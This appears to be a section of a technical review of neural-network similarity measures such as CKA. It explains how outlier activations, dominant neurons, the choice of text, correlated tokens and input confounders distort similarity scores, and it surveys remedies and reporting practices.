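Debiased CKA leaves out the comparison of each input with itself, so it would return to about 0 for the unrelated layers with one shared outlier. But if two inputs have these extreme activations, the dot product between them is as large as the dot product of each with itself. Debiased CKA keeps the dot product between different inputs, so it rises to about 0.98 again. In transformers, outliers usually come in groups that point in the same direction.

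### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a few enormous values in the residual streams of many models. The paper counts an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four out of about 40,000 activations on a short text qualified. The largest was above 2,000, while the median was 0.2. All four were in neurons 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly after layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30.

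In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token, while in Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B they also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

In LLaMA2-7B, a token with an activation of 2,000 has a vector roughly 100 times as long as an ordinary token's. Suppose each row of the activation matrix is a token, the texts are 512 tokens long, and every first token has the same vector, with 100 times the typical length. First tokens then account for about 95% of the layer's variance. Two such layers would have a CKA of at least 0.90 even if their activations on all other tokens were unrelated, because both layers separate first tokens from the rest.

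Maximum neuron correlation would barely change if only two of the 4,096 neurons spiked, since those two are only 0.05% of the neurons being averaged. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also found outliers in MLP neurons in a few early and late layers, again at first tokens and tokens with little meaning.

Averaging over the tokens of a text does not reliably solve the problem. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-style models, plain averaging gave nearly any pair of words a cosine similarity of about 1.000 because one early token dominated the average, so the researchers had to leave out the first position. Centring would remove such a component from CKA if it were the same for every text, but averaging divides it by the number of tokens, so it varies with text length. A first token with 100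 times the typical norm adds 10 times the typical norm to the average of a 10-token text, but only 5 times to that of a 20-token text. CKA between two models could then largely reflect that both received the same short and long texts.

### Dominant dimensions

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined individual neurons, which are the columns of the activation matrix. It measured how much each of the 768 neurons contributed to the cosine similarity between random Wikipedia tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one neuron contributed more than 99% of the average similarity.

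A neuron's large average does not by itself affect CKA, because centring subtracts it. In the final layer of XLNet, for example, the dominant neuron averaged 180 while the others averaged about 0. Large variance does affect CKA, so Timkey and van Schijndel also checked whether these neurons determined which tokens looked similar. They removed the dominant neurons, recomputed the similarities, and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explained. With one neuron removed, the new similarities explained 2.8% of the variation in XLNet's final layer and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. With three removed, they explained 23% in GPT-2's final layer.

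Subtracting the mean brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in most of the models. It did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three neurons had so much variance that they still determined the similarities. Wu and colleagues' 2020 comparison included both models, so its CKA scores for those layers may depend on very few neurons.

The dominant neurons often responded most strongly to full stops or to the first position, so the same few entries can make both a row and a column extreme. But a column can also be extreme without those entries. Sun and colleagues also found 10 neurons in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that had large activations on many tokens, and none of them were the neurons with massive activations.

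### Outliers in recent models

Massive activations were still common in the open models examined in 2025 and 2026. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models by placing each vocabulary token at the start of a text. In every model, more than 98% of tokens produced massive activations in that position. One or two early sublayers add the large values to the residual stream, which carries them forward until late sublayers nearly cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Between those sublayers, the hidden states of outlier tokens point in almost the same direction, whatever the token.

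With one row per token, this life cycle should produce a block of very similar middle layers in a CKA heatmap, with the first and last few layers outside it. This is an inference from how the activations behave, but it would be a simple explanation for such a block that doesn't require all the middle layers to encode text in the same way.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to a single neuron in each of six models from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is neuron 894 in the normalised input to an early feed-forward sublayer. In one example, its value at the first token was 8.8, while every other neuron was below 2 in absolute value, and the sublayer's output reached magnitudes of around 400. Random input vectors had the same effect, provided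 that neuron 894 had the largest value. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports extremely long first-token vectors in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the outlier token can become hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others.

Some models have massive activations only under certain conditions. In Gemma-2-2B, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found them only when the text began with the model's special start marker. Every pair of layers in this model scored at least 0.8 in Usama and Jung's comparison. Repeating that comparison without the marker would test whether outliers caused the uniformly high scores.

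Architectural changes can remove most of the effect. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better.

| Design | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, normalising before each sublayer | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each sublayer | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 |
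| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 153 | 10.0 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 202 | 10.0 |

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) likewise found that gated attention reduced massive activations in Pythia-410M and a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model. A gated model and a standard one could therefore have a low CKA simply because only one has outliers.

Some outliers are harmless to CKA because centring subtracts any offset common to the tokens. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues on models with the Qwen3 architecture, in which the largest outliers late in training came mostly from such an offset.

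### Blocks of similar layers in image networks

The clearest evidence that a few inputs can determine a CKA heatmap comes from image classifiers. In 2021, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith reported that networks that are very deep or wide relative to the size of their training set contain long runs of layers with high CKA with one another, which they called the block structure. It appeared only where the first principal direction accounted for much of each layer's variance and was shared across the block. Yet the blocks in two networks trained from different random initializations were very dissimilar.

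Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) explain both findings in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*. They projected every test image onto the first principal direction of a layer inside the block. A few images had values orders of magnitude above the median, and these were the same images throughout the block. In one copy of a 164-layer ResNet, they all had blue backgrounds, and in another copy they had white ones. Plain blue images activated the first copy even more strongly than the photographs did, while plain white images had much less effect on it.

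The researchers then recomputed CKA without the most dominant images. Removing 10% of the images eliminated the block structure in all three copies they examined, and in one copy removing 1% was enough. The layers were much less similar on the remaining images. They had used debiased CKA in small batches, so this is also evidence that correcting for sample size does not protect against a group of similar outliers.

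The blocks still had meaning, because background colour is a real property of the images and many layers preserved it. But a high score in the original heatmap was a poor guide to how those layers treated most of the images.

### A theorem about moving some of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far such changes can lower the score. Start with a centred activation matrix $X$ and make a copy $Y$. In the copy, leave a set $S$ of the inputs in place and move all the others a distance $c$ in the same direction. If $\rho$ is the share of inputs that stay in place, then as $c$ grows

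$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X}$$

where PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions from the previous section, and the mean in the denominator is over all inputs.

This happens because a large enough shift dominates everything else in $Y$, so the Gram matrix of $Y$ reflects only which inputs moved and which stayed. The limit measures how strongly $X$ already separated these two groups. If their average positions in $X$ were nearly the same, the limit is close to 0.

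Moving a single input is a special case. For 10,000 inputs with 10 equally variable directions, moving an input of typical length gives a limit of $\sqrt{10}/9{,}999$, or about 0.0003. In the earlier example, the outlier was 300 times the typical length, and the score was 0.035 and still falling.

Davari and colleagues point out that the shift may not affect the next layer, because that layer's weights can be orthogonal to the direction of movement. They also show that one can move a whole class of inputs further from the others without crossing the boundary that separates them or narrowing the gap. The same linear classifier would still work, but CKA could fall sharply.

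The first test used artificial data, with 10,000 points in each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes that were just far enough apart to separate. Moving one cube away leaves all the distances within each cube unchanged, but linear CKA quickly dropped below 0.2. This agrees with the theorem, which gives a limit of about 0.11 for these cubes. Whether the drop is a flaw is partly a matter of judgment, because the gap between the cubes grew enormously and a measure of overall layout should arguably register that.

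A second test used the last hidden layer of an image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Moving one class's activations away from the decision boundaries lowered CKA to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier still labelled both the original and the moved activations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of just one image also lowered CKA greatly, but only at distances in the thousands, which Davari and colleagues acknowledge is relatively far. Such distances are more plausible in language models because of massive activations.

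High CKA scores can also be misleading. The early layers of a trained network had fairly high CKA with those of an untrained network and of a network that had memorised random labels, even though the three networks' filters looked completely different and were not equally useful.

### Changing CKA on purpose

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce chosen CKA heatmaps. They took a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and continued training it with a two-part loss. One part kept the outputs close to those of the original network, and the other pushed the CKA between every pair of layers towards a target. If validation accuracy fell too far, the procedure automatically reduced the weight of the second part. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

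| Target | Linear CKA | RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| High CKA between first and last layers | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| High CKA between all layers | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4 | 84.3 |

The method could make heatmaps resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, and the resulting networks all had accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. The researchers also made the heatmaps of wide ResNets match that of a narrow one, which removed the block structure. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points and rose in one case.

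Training did not specify how the networks should reach these targets. In the network with high CKA between all layers, the last hidden layer moved some images of a single class far from everything else, which is much the same method as the theorem describes.

This is strong evidence that accuracy does not determine the CKA between layers. It is weaker evidence about ordinary comparisons, because normal training does not optimise CKA. Davari and colleagues similarly note that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications. They recommend using several measures, especially when little is known about a model's training.

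### Remedies

Leaving out the first token is the easiest fix, and it loses little information because that token's activations hardly vary between texts. It is not enough for models with outliers at punctuation or common words. It is safer to check the norm of every row and remove any input that is extreme in either layer from both.

Alternatively, we can scale every input's vector to the same length. In the example with 10 neurons, this returns CKA to about 0.001. For the texts of 512 tokens, it reduces the first tokens' share of the variance from 95% to roughly 0.2%. This makes sense in a standard transformer because each sublayer normalises the vector before using it, which removes its length anyway. However, scaling does lose some relevant information, since the length affects how much the next update can change the vector's direction.

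Standardising divides each neuron's activations by their standard deviation. Of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel tested against human similarity judgements, it was the most successful, improving the match in all but the early layers of BERT. It also reduces the effect of massive activations that occur in two neurons out of thousands. But it would do nothing in the example with 10 neurons, because they already have equal variance and the extreme input accounts for 90% of it. Clipping the extreme activations at 5 would lower the correlation in that example from 0.9 to about 0.002. Clipping can also change a study's conclusion, as it did for the BLOOMZ models in the previous section.

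Removing the top principal directions deals with both outlier tokens and outlier dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven directions, which generally helped, but the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still agreed poorly with human judgements. Removing only one direction worked better for RoBERTa, but no number worked well for GPT-2.

For maximum neuron correlation, one could replace each neuron's activations with their ranks. The shared extreme value would then be the highest of 10,000 ranks and contribute only 0.0003 to the correlation. Ranks are less suitable for MLP neurons that are usually inactive, because the correlation would depend mostly on the order of thousands of activations near zero and very little on the rare strong ones that have most of the effect.

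An RBF kernel limits the influence of a lone outlier, because the outlier's similarity to other inputs cannot fall below 0, but it may not help with a distant group. In the test with two cubes, RBF CKA also fell when the bandwidth was the median distance between inputs or half of it. It stayed high at a fifth of the median, but a bandwidth that small makes the score less informative about networks. As the bandwidth widens, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA. Nguyen and colleagues found that RBF and cosine kernels were also sensitive to dominant images, although the blocks were less pronounced.

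### Ordinal similarity and manifold approximation

Two newer measures change how the comparison works. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, use only the order of distances. Their triplet similarity index is the probability that two layers agree on whether input $i$ is closer to $j$ or to $k$:

$$\mathrm{TSI}=P\big[\operatorname{sign}(d_X(i,j)-d_X(i,k))=\operatorname{sign}(d_Y(i,j)-d_Y(i,k))\big]$$

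The triplet index is about 0.5 for unrelated layers, whatever their width or the number of inputs, provided ties are rare. If 2% of the inputs change in one of two otherwise identical layers, about 94% of triplets contain none of them, so the index cannot fall below 0.94. Soares and colleagues tested this bound on 1,000 random points and on 10,000 image representations from a vision transformer. As they moved 2% of the inputs further away, CKA fell to near 0 while the triplet index stayed close to its bound. Nearest-neighbour overlap also collapsed, because they found neighbours using dot products, which can make a very long vector seem close to many inputs.

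The index also takes little compute to estimate, because about 18,000 random triplets are enough to come within 0.01 of the exact value with 95% probability, regardless of the number of inputs.

The triplet index ignores changes that keep each input's neighbours in the same order. If four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002, and the last one moves to 1,001, it stays at 1. A related index for four inputs, based on whether $i$ and $j$ are closer together than $k$ and $l$, drops to 1/3.

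The guarantee covers extreme inputs but not extreme neurons. If one neuron has most of a layer's variance, it largely determines the distances and therefore their order, so ordinal similarity would still need standardised neurons.

Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, keep the cosine between two tables but fill the tables differently. For each input $i$, only its $k$ nearest neighbours get an entry above zero:

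$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ is the value that makes every row's total the same. A distant input therefore gets no more weight than any other and is unlikely to be among its neighbours' nearest inputs. In a version of the test with two separated groups, the score stayed high as the distance grew. Block structure in a ResNet-50 also faded, especially in the later layers.

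On the ReSi benchmark, the new measure had the best average rank for image networks, but ordinary CKA with an RBF kernel clearly did best for the language models BERT and ALBERT. A measure limited to near neighbours may lose useful information about overall layout. Neither BERT nor ALBERT is a recent GPT-style model, so the benchmark does not establish which measure is more robust to massive activations.

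The table summarises which outliers each remedy handles and what it gives up.

| Remedy | Extreme inputs | Extreme neurons | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out extreme inputs | yes | only if extreme on those inputs alone | those inputs |
| Scaling inputs to equal length | yes | no | lengths |
| Standardising neurons | only if few neurons spike | yes | differences in variance, invariance to rotation |
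| Clipping | yes | partly | sizes of extreme activations, invariance to rotation |
| Removing top directions | yes | yes | everything else along those directions |
| Ranks within each neuron | yes | yes | sizes of all activations |
| RBF kernel | lone ones | no | differences between large distances |
| Triplet index | yes | no | sizes of distances |
| Manifold approximation | yes | no | layout beyond near neighbours |

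### Whether the largest directions matter

All of these remedies assume that the largest activations have too much influence on the score. But some activations may be large because the model depends on them. Sun and colleagues' experiments with LLaMA2-7B partly support this objection. Setting four massive activations to zero made the model's perplexity infinite and lowered its average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. The model's performance therefore depends on these activations being present, but their small variations from text to text have almost no effect on it.

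*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found that suppressing massive activations harmed some models but not others. When Timkey and van Schijndel set individual neurons to zero, those that dominated cosine similarity in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had very little influence on the predictions. The mismatch between a neuron's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. In the image networks, Nguyen and colleagues penalised the first principal direction whenever it held more than 20% of a layer's variance, which removed the block structure without reducing accuracy.

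Removing all the largest directions would also discard the agreement between separately trained networks that Kornblith and colleagues found in those directions. Reporting CKA both with and without the extreme inputs or neurons is therefore more informative. If two layers score 0.95 with first tokens and 0.40 without them, both separate first tokens from the rest but arrange the other tokens quite differently.

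## How the choice of text changes the scores

The same two layers can have very different similarity scores on different sets of texts. Suppose layer A has one neuron for a text's topic and one for its tense, while layer B has one for topic and one for formality. Each neuron's value is 1 or −1. On texts where the three properties vary independently, linear CKA and maximum neuron correlation are both 0.5, because the topic neurons match and the others don't. On texts that differ only in topic, CKA is 1, because the other two neurons are constant and centring turns them into zeros. On texts that share a topic but vary independently in tense and formality, CKA is 0.

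Wu and colleagues' check on a second treebank covers little of this range, since both collections were English text with one row per word.

### How well scores carry over to other inputs

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, computed linear CKA for 276 pairings of 23 language models, including each model with itself. They used four sets of prompts: encyclopaedia text (WikiText), two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The GSM8K and WikiText scores matched each other relatively poorly.

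The rows may explain part of this. Potter and colleagues recorded only the last token of each prompt and averaged the scores over all pairs of layers. Word problems nearly always end in a question mark, while encyclopaedia passages end in many ways. In the lower layers, a token's activations depend heavily on which token it is, so what those layers represented could differ between the two sets of prompts for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

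The most thorough test used images. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets, from everyday photographs to medical scans. On each dataset they computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models. Then, for each pair of datasets, they correlated the two lists of scores. These correlations averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

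The scores differed between datasets, but the ordering of the model pairs stayed largely the same. A correlation of 0.756 means that the scores on one dataset account for only about 57% of the variation in the scores on another. Pairs with a very high or very low average CKA changed least.

Training objective affected the consistency of similarities more than architecture or size did. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and least consistent between models trained on class labels and models trained on captioned images. Language models mostly learn by predicting unlabelled text, which might make their ordering fairly stable too, but vision models alone are not enough evidence for that.

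Conclusions about convergence also depended on the dataset. Models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations on photographs of flowers or pets. The relation was weak on ImageNet, a large and varied collection, where many pairs of accurate models had a low CKA.

Ciernik and colleagues also tested how many images are needed for a stable score, using ImageNet subsets with 1 to 40 images from each of 1,000 classes. Linear CKA became stable at about 10,000 images. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel ($\sigma=0.2$) needed 30,000 and still varied slightly more between samples. Several of the language-model studies in earlier sections used between 500 and about 1,000 texts. The number needed may differ for text, but the image results are a reason to recompute a score on several samples before trusting it.

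### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Inputs with similar pixels, such as two photographs of blue sky, get similar activations in the first layers of almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* that this similarity between inputs is a confounder, a common cause that makes two layers look related. Both layers' Gram matrices reflect it, so CKA can be high even for two random networks.

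Their correction removes the pattern by regression. Let $K_0$ be the table of dot products between the raw inputs, and let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the Gram matrices of the two layers. The computation has four steps:

1. Find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits each layer's table. For the first layer it is
$$\alpha_1=\frac{\langle K_0,K_1\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle}$$
2. Subtract it, which leaves $D_1=K_1-\alpha_1K_0$, and do the same for the second layer.
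3. Set any negative eigenvalues of $D_1$ and $D_2$ to zero. The subtraction can leave a table that no set of activations could produce, and this step turns it back into a valid Gram matrix. (The method also rescales the table, which makes no difference to CKA.)
4. Compute CKA from the two corrected tables.

For example, suppose the raw inputs differ only in a property $t$, which is 1 or −1. Each layer encodes $t$ in a neuron with variance 3 and has a second neuron, with variance 1, that encodes a property unrelated to $t$ and to the other layer's property. CKA is then $9/(9+1)=0.9$. The regression subtracts the part due to $t$ from both tables, so the corrected score is 0. Rotating a layer or scaling it uniformly still doesn't change the corrected score.

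The method would subtract $t$ even if training had taught both networks to preserve it, so a low corrected score doesn't mean that two layers have little in common.

### What the correction changed

Cui and colleagues made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained image classifier. In the first layer, CKA was 0.99 between the random networks and 0.95 between the trained network and a fine-tuned copy. After correction, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72, so the trained network and its copy now scored higher, as one would expect. However, the demonstration used only 20 images, and so few inputs inflate ordinary CKA whether or not they resemble one another.

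A larger, more convincing test used 50 pairs of random networks and 50 pairs of networks trained on two different photograph collections. It measured the share of trained pairs that scored clearly above the random ones. Averaged over the network's eight blocks, this share rose from 24% with ordinary CKA to 50% with the corrected version. In the third and fourth blocks, the corrected version distinguished all of the trained pairs from the random ones, while ordinary CKA distinguished none. Neither version distinguished any in the last four blocks, where training on the two collections may have produced different features.

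In their experiment on text, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa separately in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian to rate how similar two sentences are. They expected a language further from English to change the model more, and measured distance by how easily a classifier could tell the languages apart. By that reasoning, CKA between the original and fine-tuned models should rise with closeness to English. The rank correlation between CKA and closeness was slightly negative for ordinary CKA (−0.231) and positive for the corrected version (0.717).

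The experiment compared each fine-tuned model with the original on text in that model's language, so ordinary CKA mixed the effect of fine-tuning with differences between the test sets. Four languages are few for a rank correlation, and the expectation about Russian could be wrong. In another test, on whether similar networks have similar accuracy on corrupted images, the correction barely helped, raising the rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

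Cui and colleagues say that ordinary CKA is still meaningful within a single dataset, where they expect it and the corrected version to support similar conclusions. The correction matters when a study compares scores from different datasets. It assumes that the input structure simply adds to the network's contribution, which is less plausible in deep layers.

### Repeated words and shared positions

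Cui and colleagues did not test comparisons with one row per token, but the argument should apply to them. Tokens have no pixels, so $K_0$ needs another definition. An obvious choice is a table with 1 where two rows hold the same token and 0 elsewhere.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) shows that this table describes the starting vectors well if the vectors of different tokens are almost at right angles, as they are in the untrained GPT-2 models discussed earlier.

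Repetition could also dominate the scores of trained layers. Suppose half of each layer's variance depends only on which word a row holds, and the two layers agree perfectly about words. The other half depends on context and is unrelated in the two layers. If two random rows hold the same word 1% of the time, the word half has about 100 effective dimensions. If the context half has 1,000, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{0.5^2/100}{0.5^2/100+0.5^2/1000}\approx0.91$$

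The layers share nothing about context, yet they score 0.91.

Position can have the same effect. GPT-2's position vectors give tokens at the same position in different passages something in common. Centring subtracts one average over all rows, so it doesn't remove the differences between positions. The strongest case is the first token, which has extreme activations in many models. Maximum neuron correlation has the same problem, since two neurons that respond to position will match even if their models use that information differently.

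A simple control for either measure would be to subtract from each row the average of all rows with the same token, then recompute the score. The remainder reflects how a word's activations vary with its context. This requires dropping rare words, because a word that occurs only once would become a row of zeros. Another option is to sample one occurrence of each word, but this gives rare words much more influence.

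There is some evidence that linear CKA depends on more than which words the text contains. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared language models' activations on captions with vision models' activations on the matching pictures. Scrambling the captions lowered linear CKA, although it kept every word. Keeping only the nouns, or only the nouns and verbs, lowered it too. But scrambled text is unusual input for a language model, so part of the drop may come from the models handling it badly.

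### Common words and predictable sentences

Similarity between language models and text-embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search, was also higher for more frequent words in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) ran single English words through six models of each type, sorted the words by frequency, and measured similarity within overlapping groups of 500.

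Similarity was close to a linear function of $f^{-1/2}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer falls about 10 times as far short of the best possible similarity. Bangachev and colleagues interpret this as estimation error. A model trained on more examples of a word has a less noisy representation of it, and the error of an average is proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples.

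The study's main measure was the overlap of nearest neighbours, but ordinary and debiased CKA gave the same trend. The trend in neighbour overlap held when the analysis included only words that are a single token in every model, or only words of one part of speech. It was somewhat weaker between two language models, which is the comparison that matters most here.

For sentences, probability may explain the scores better than word frequency does. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) measured how consistently groups of language models represented individual six-word sentences. Consistency rose with the sentence's probability (a partial correlation of 0.19), while word frequency added little after controlling for probability and meaning (about 0.04). The two findings are compatible, because a word on its own has no context and its predictability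 therefore depends almost entirely on its frequency. Either way, common, predictable text should give somewhat higher scores than technical or unusual text, even for the same pair of models.

### One token, every token or an average

A researcher must also choose which activations become rows. *Unraveling Syntax* stacked the activations at every position of every sequence, whereas Usama and Chang used only the last token of each problem. Using only the last token largely removes the effect of repeated words if all prompts end with the same token at a similar position, but it also limits the comparison to activations from just before the model answers.

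Averaging over a text's tokens also changes the comparison. Suppose 20% of the variance in token activations comes from something common to the whole text, such as its topic, and the rest varies independently from token to token. Averaging 128 tokens divides the token-specific variance by 128, so the common part accounts for 97% of the variance in the averages. CKA between averages then mostly measures how similarly the two layers represent topics, even if topics are a small part of what either layer encodes.

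Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared CKA scores for prompt tokens and generated tokens. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 captions and recorded its final-layer activations on the prompt and on the 128 tokens it generated. They computed debiased CKA between these activations and a vision model's representations of the matching pictures. With the same language model, captions and pictures, averaging over the generated tokens gave a score of 0.410, compared with 0.184 for averaging over the prompt tokens.

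The average over generated tokens also scored higher than any single generated token. This advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues shuffled the pairs of captions and pictures, so averaging alone does not explain it. Averaging prompt tokens did not improve on the best individual prompt tokens, probably because early prompt tokens have no access to the rest of the caption.

Generated tokens create a new difficulty in comparing two language models because each model writes its own text. Wang and colleagues ran text from OLMo3-7B-Think through Qwen3-14B. The similarity to the pictures rose and then fell as they averaged more tokens. One of the texts placed the Poolbeg power station, which is in Dublin, in Ontario. Both models would have to process the same generated passages to separate what a model writes from how it represents text.

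Matching tokens by position can be misleading too. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.9997 between English sentences and their French translations in Mistral-7B. It computed CKA separately for each sentence pair, matching tokens by position up to the end of the shorter sentence. But the fifth token of an English sentence and the fifth token of its translation often mean different things. Each comparison also had few tokens and thousands of neurons, and Mistral-7B has extreme activations at the first token. If the first token's activation vector were 100 times as long as the others, it could by itself put the score above 0.999, so the reported average is poor evidence that the model represents translations alike.

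### Why neighbouring tokens are not independent

Forty thousand tokens sound like a large sample, but they contain less information than 40,000 unrelated inputs. Tokens in one passage share a topic, a style and often a sentence. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the resulting dependence in five language models with

$$c(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi_T\right]$$

where $\phi_T$ is a token's activation vector, centred and scaled, and $\tau$ is the number of tokens between the two positions. The dependence generally increased with depth. At long distances it levelled off above zero, because each passage has an average activation vector of its own. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens can explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations, and that the dependence itself changes with position in the text.

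We can estimate the effect on chance scores. Take a neuron in each of two unrelated layers. Let $m$ be the number of tokens from each passage, and let $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ be the correlations between two tokens of the same passage for each neuron. The chance correlation between the neurons then varies as much as it would with only

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

independent tokens. With 40,000 tokens from 78 passages of 512 tokens, and both correlations equal to 0.2, this effective number is about 1,900. For two layers of width 768 with evenly spread variance, the chance baseline for linear CKA rises from 0.02 to 0.29, and that for maximum neuron correlation from 0.02 to 0.09.

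Longer passages hardly help. With 78 passages and the same correlations, the effective number cannot exceed about 1,950, however long they are. Taking 40 tokens from each of 1,000 passages would raise it to about 15,600 without changing the total number of tokens. Real correlations differ between neurons and decline with distance, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the problem. If dependence increases with depth, the baseline should also be higher in upper layers.

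Debiased CKA does not solve this, because it keeps the comparisons between different tokens of the same passage. In the example, it would still average about 0.28. One could extend the correction by leaving out all pairs of tokens from the same passage.

A permutation test that shuffles individual tokens is worse than no test in this situation, because the unrelated layers would almost always appear significantly similar. Shuffling breaks up the passages in one layer, so the shuffled scores in the example would be about 0.01, far below the unrelated layers' score of 0.29.

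Researchers can fix this by shuffling whole passages, as in the calibration described earlier. If the passages all have the same length, every token keeps its position, so the baseline also includes any similarity that comes from position alone. Confidence intervals should likewise be computed by resampling passages instead of tokens. Another option is to subtract each passage's average from its tokens, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did to remove the passage-wide component, but the score then reflects only how the layers arrange tokens within passages.

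### What to report about the inputs

A reader can interpret a similarity score only with a description of its inputs. A good description would be, with invented numbers: "40,000 tokens from 1,000 English Wikipedia passages, 40 consecutive tokens from each, first tokens excluded, one row per token; linear CKA 0.62, or 0.11 after shuffling whole passages." In general, a report should state:

- the source, language and subject of the text, and any prompt template around it
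- whether a row is a token, a word or a whole text, and how the rows match if the models use different tokenisers
- which positions the study recorded and, for generated text, which model wrote it
- how it averaged over tokens, and how much the texts vary in length
- the number of rows and the number of separate passages they come from
- which tokens it excluded, and any clipping or scaling of activations
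- the chance baseline, and whether the shuffling moved tokens or whole passages
- the score on at least one other kind of text, with the same number of rows and passages

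## What a score says about the information in a layer

Someone who calls two layers similar may mean that they hold the same information, that this information is equally easy to read out of both, or that the two models use it in the same way. Even in a very small example, one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Suppose layer A has one neuron, whose activation is a word's position in a line of eight words, from 1 to 8. Layer B has eight neurons, and a different one is active for each position. Each layer determines the other, so they hold the same information, but they are not equally easy to read. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. On layer B, it can pick out the odd positions perfectly by giving only their four neurons a positive weight. On layer A, it can only split the line at one point, and the best split gets five of the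 eight positions right.

Now suppose two models both contain layer B, but the later layers of one model have zero weights on all eight neurons. The activations are identical, so linear CKA and maximum neuron correlation are both 1, yet only one of the models uses the position. No score computed from these activations alone can detect the difference, because whether a model uses the position also depends on its later weights.

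### Low CKA without a loss, and a loss without low CKA

With one input per position, linear CKA between layers A and B is $1/\sqrt7$, or 0.38. With 100 positions and 100 neurons in layer B, it would be 0.10. CKA is low because layer A places neighbouring positions close together, while layer B places all positions equally far apart. Maximum neuron correlation is also low, at 0.58 from A to B and 0.33 from B to A. CKA can be low even when a linear map converts one layer exactly into the other, as in the earlier example of stretching one direction out of 768.

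Linear CKA between two layers can be close to 1 even when one lacks information that the other has. Suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated neurons. Nine have variance 1 and carry no information about negation. The tenth is 0.1 for sentences with a negation, which make up half the data, and −0.1 for the rest. If we set the tenth neuron to zero in a copy of the layer, a linear classifier for negation falls from perfect accuracy on the original to chance on the copy, but CKA between the two is still above 0.99999.

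Maximum neuron correlation gives all ten neurons equal weight, so losing the tenth means the score from the original to the copy falls to 0.9. In a layer of 768 neurons, losing one neuron would lower the score only to 0.999.

### Why mutual information does not settle the matter

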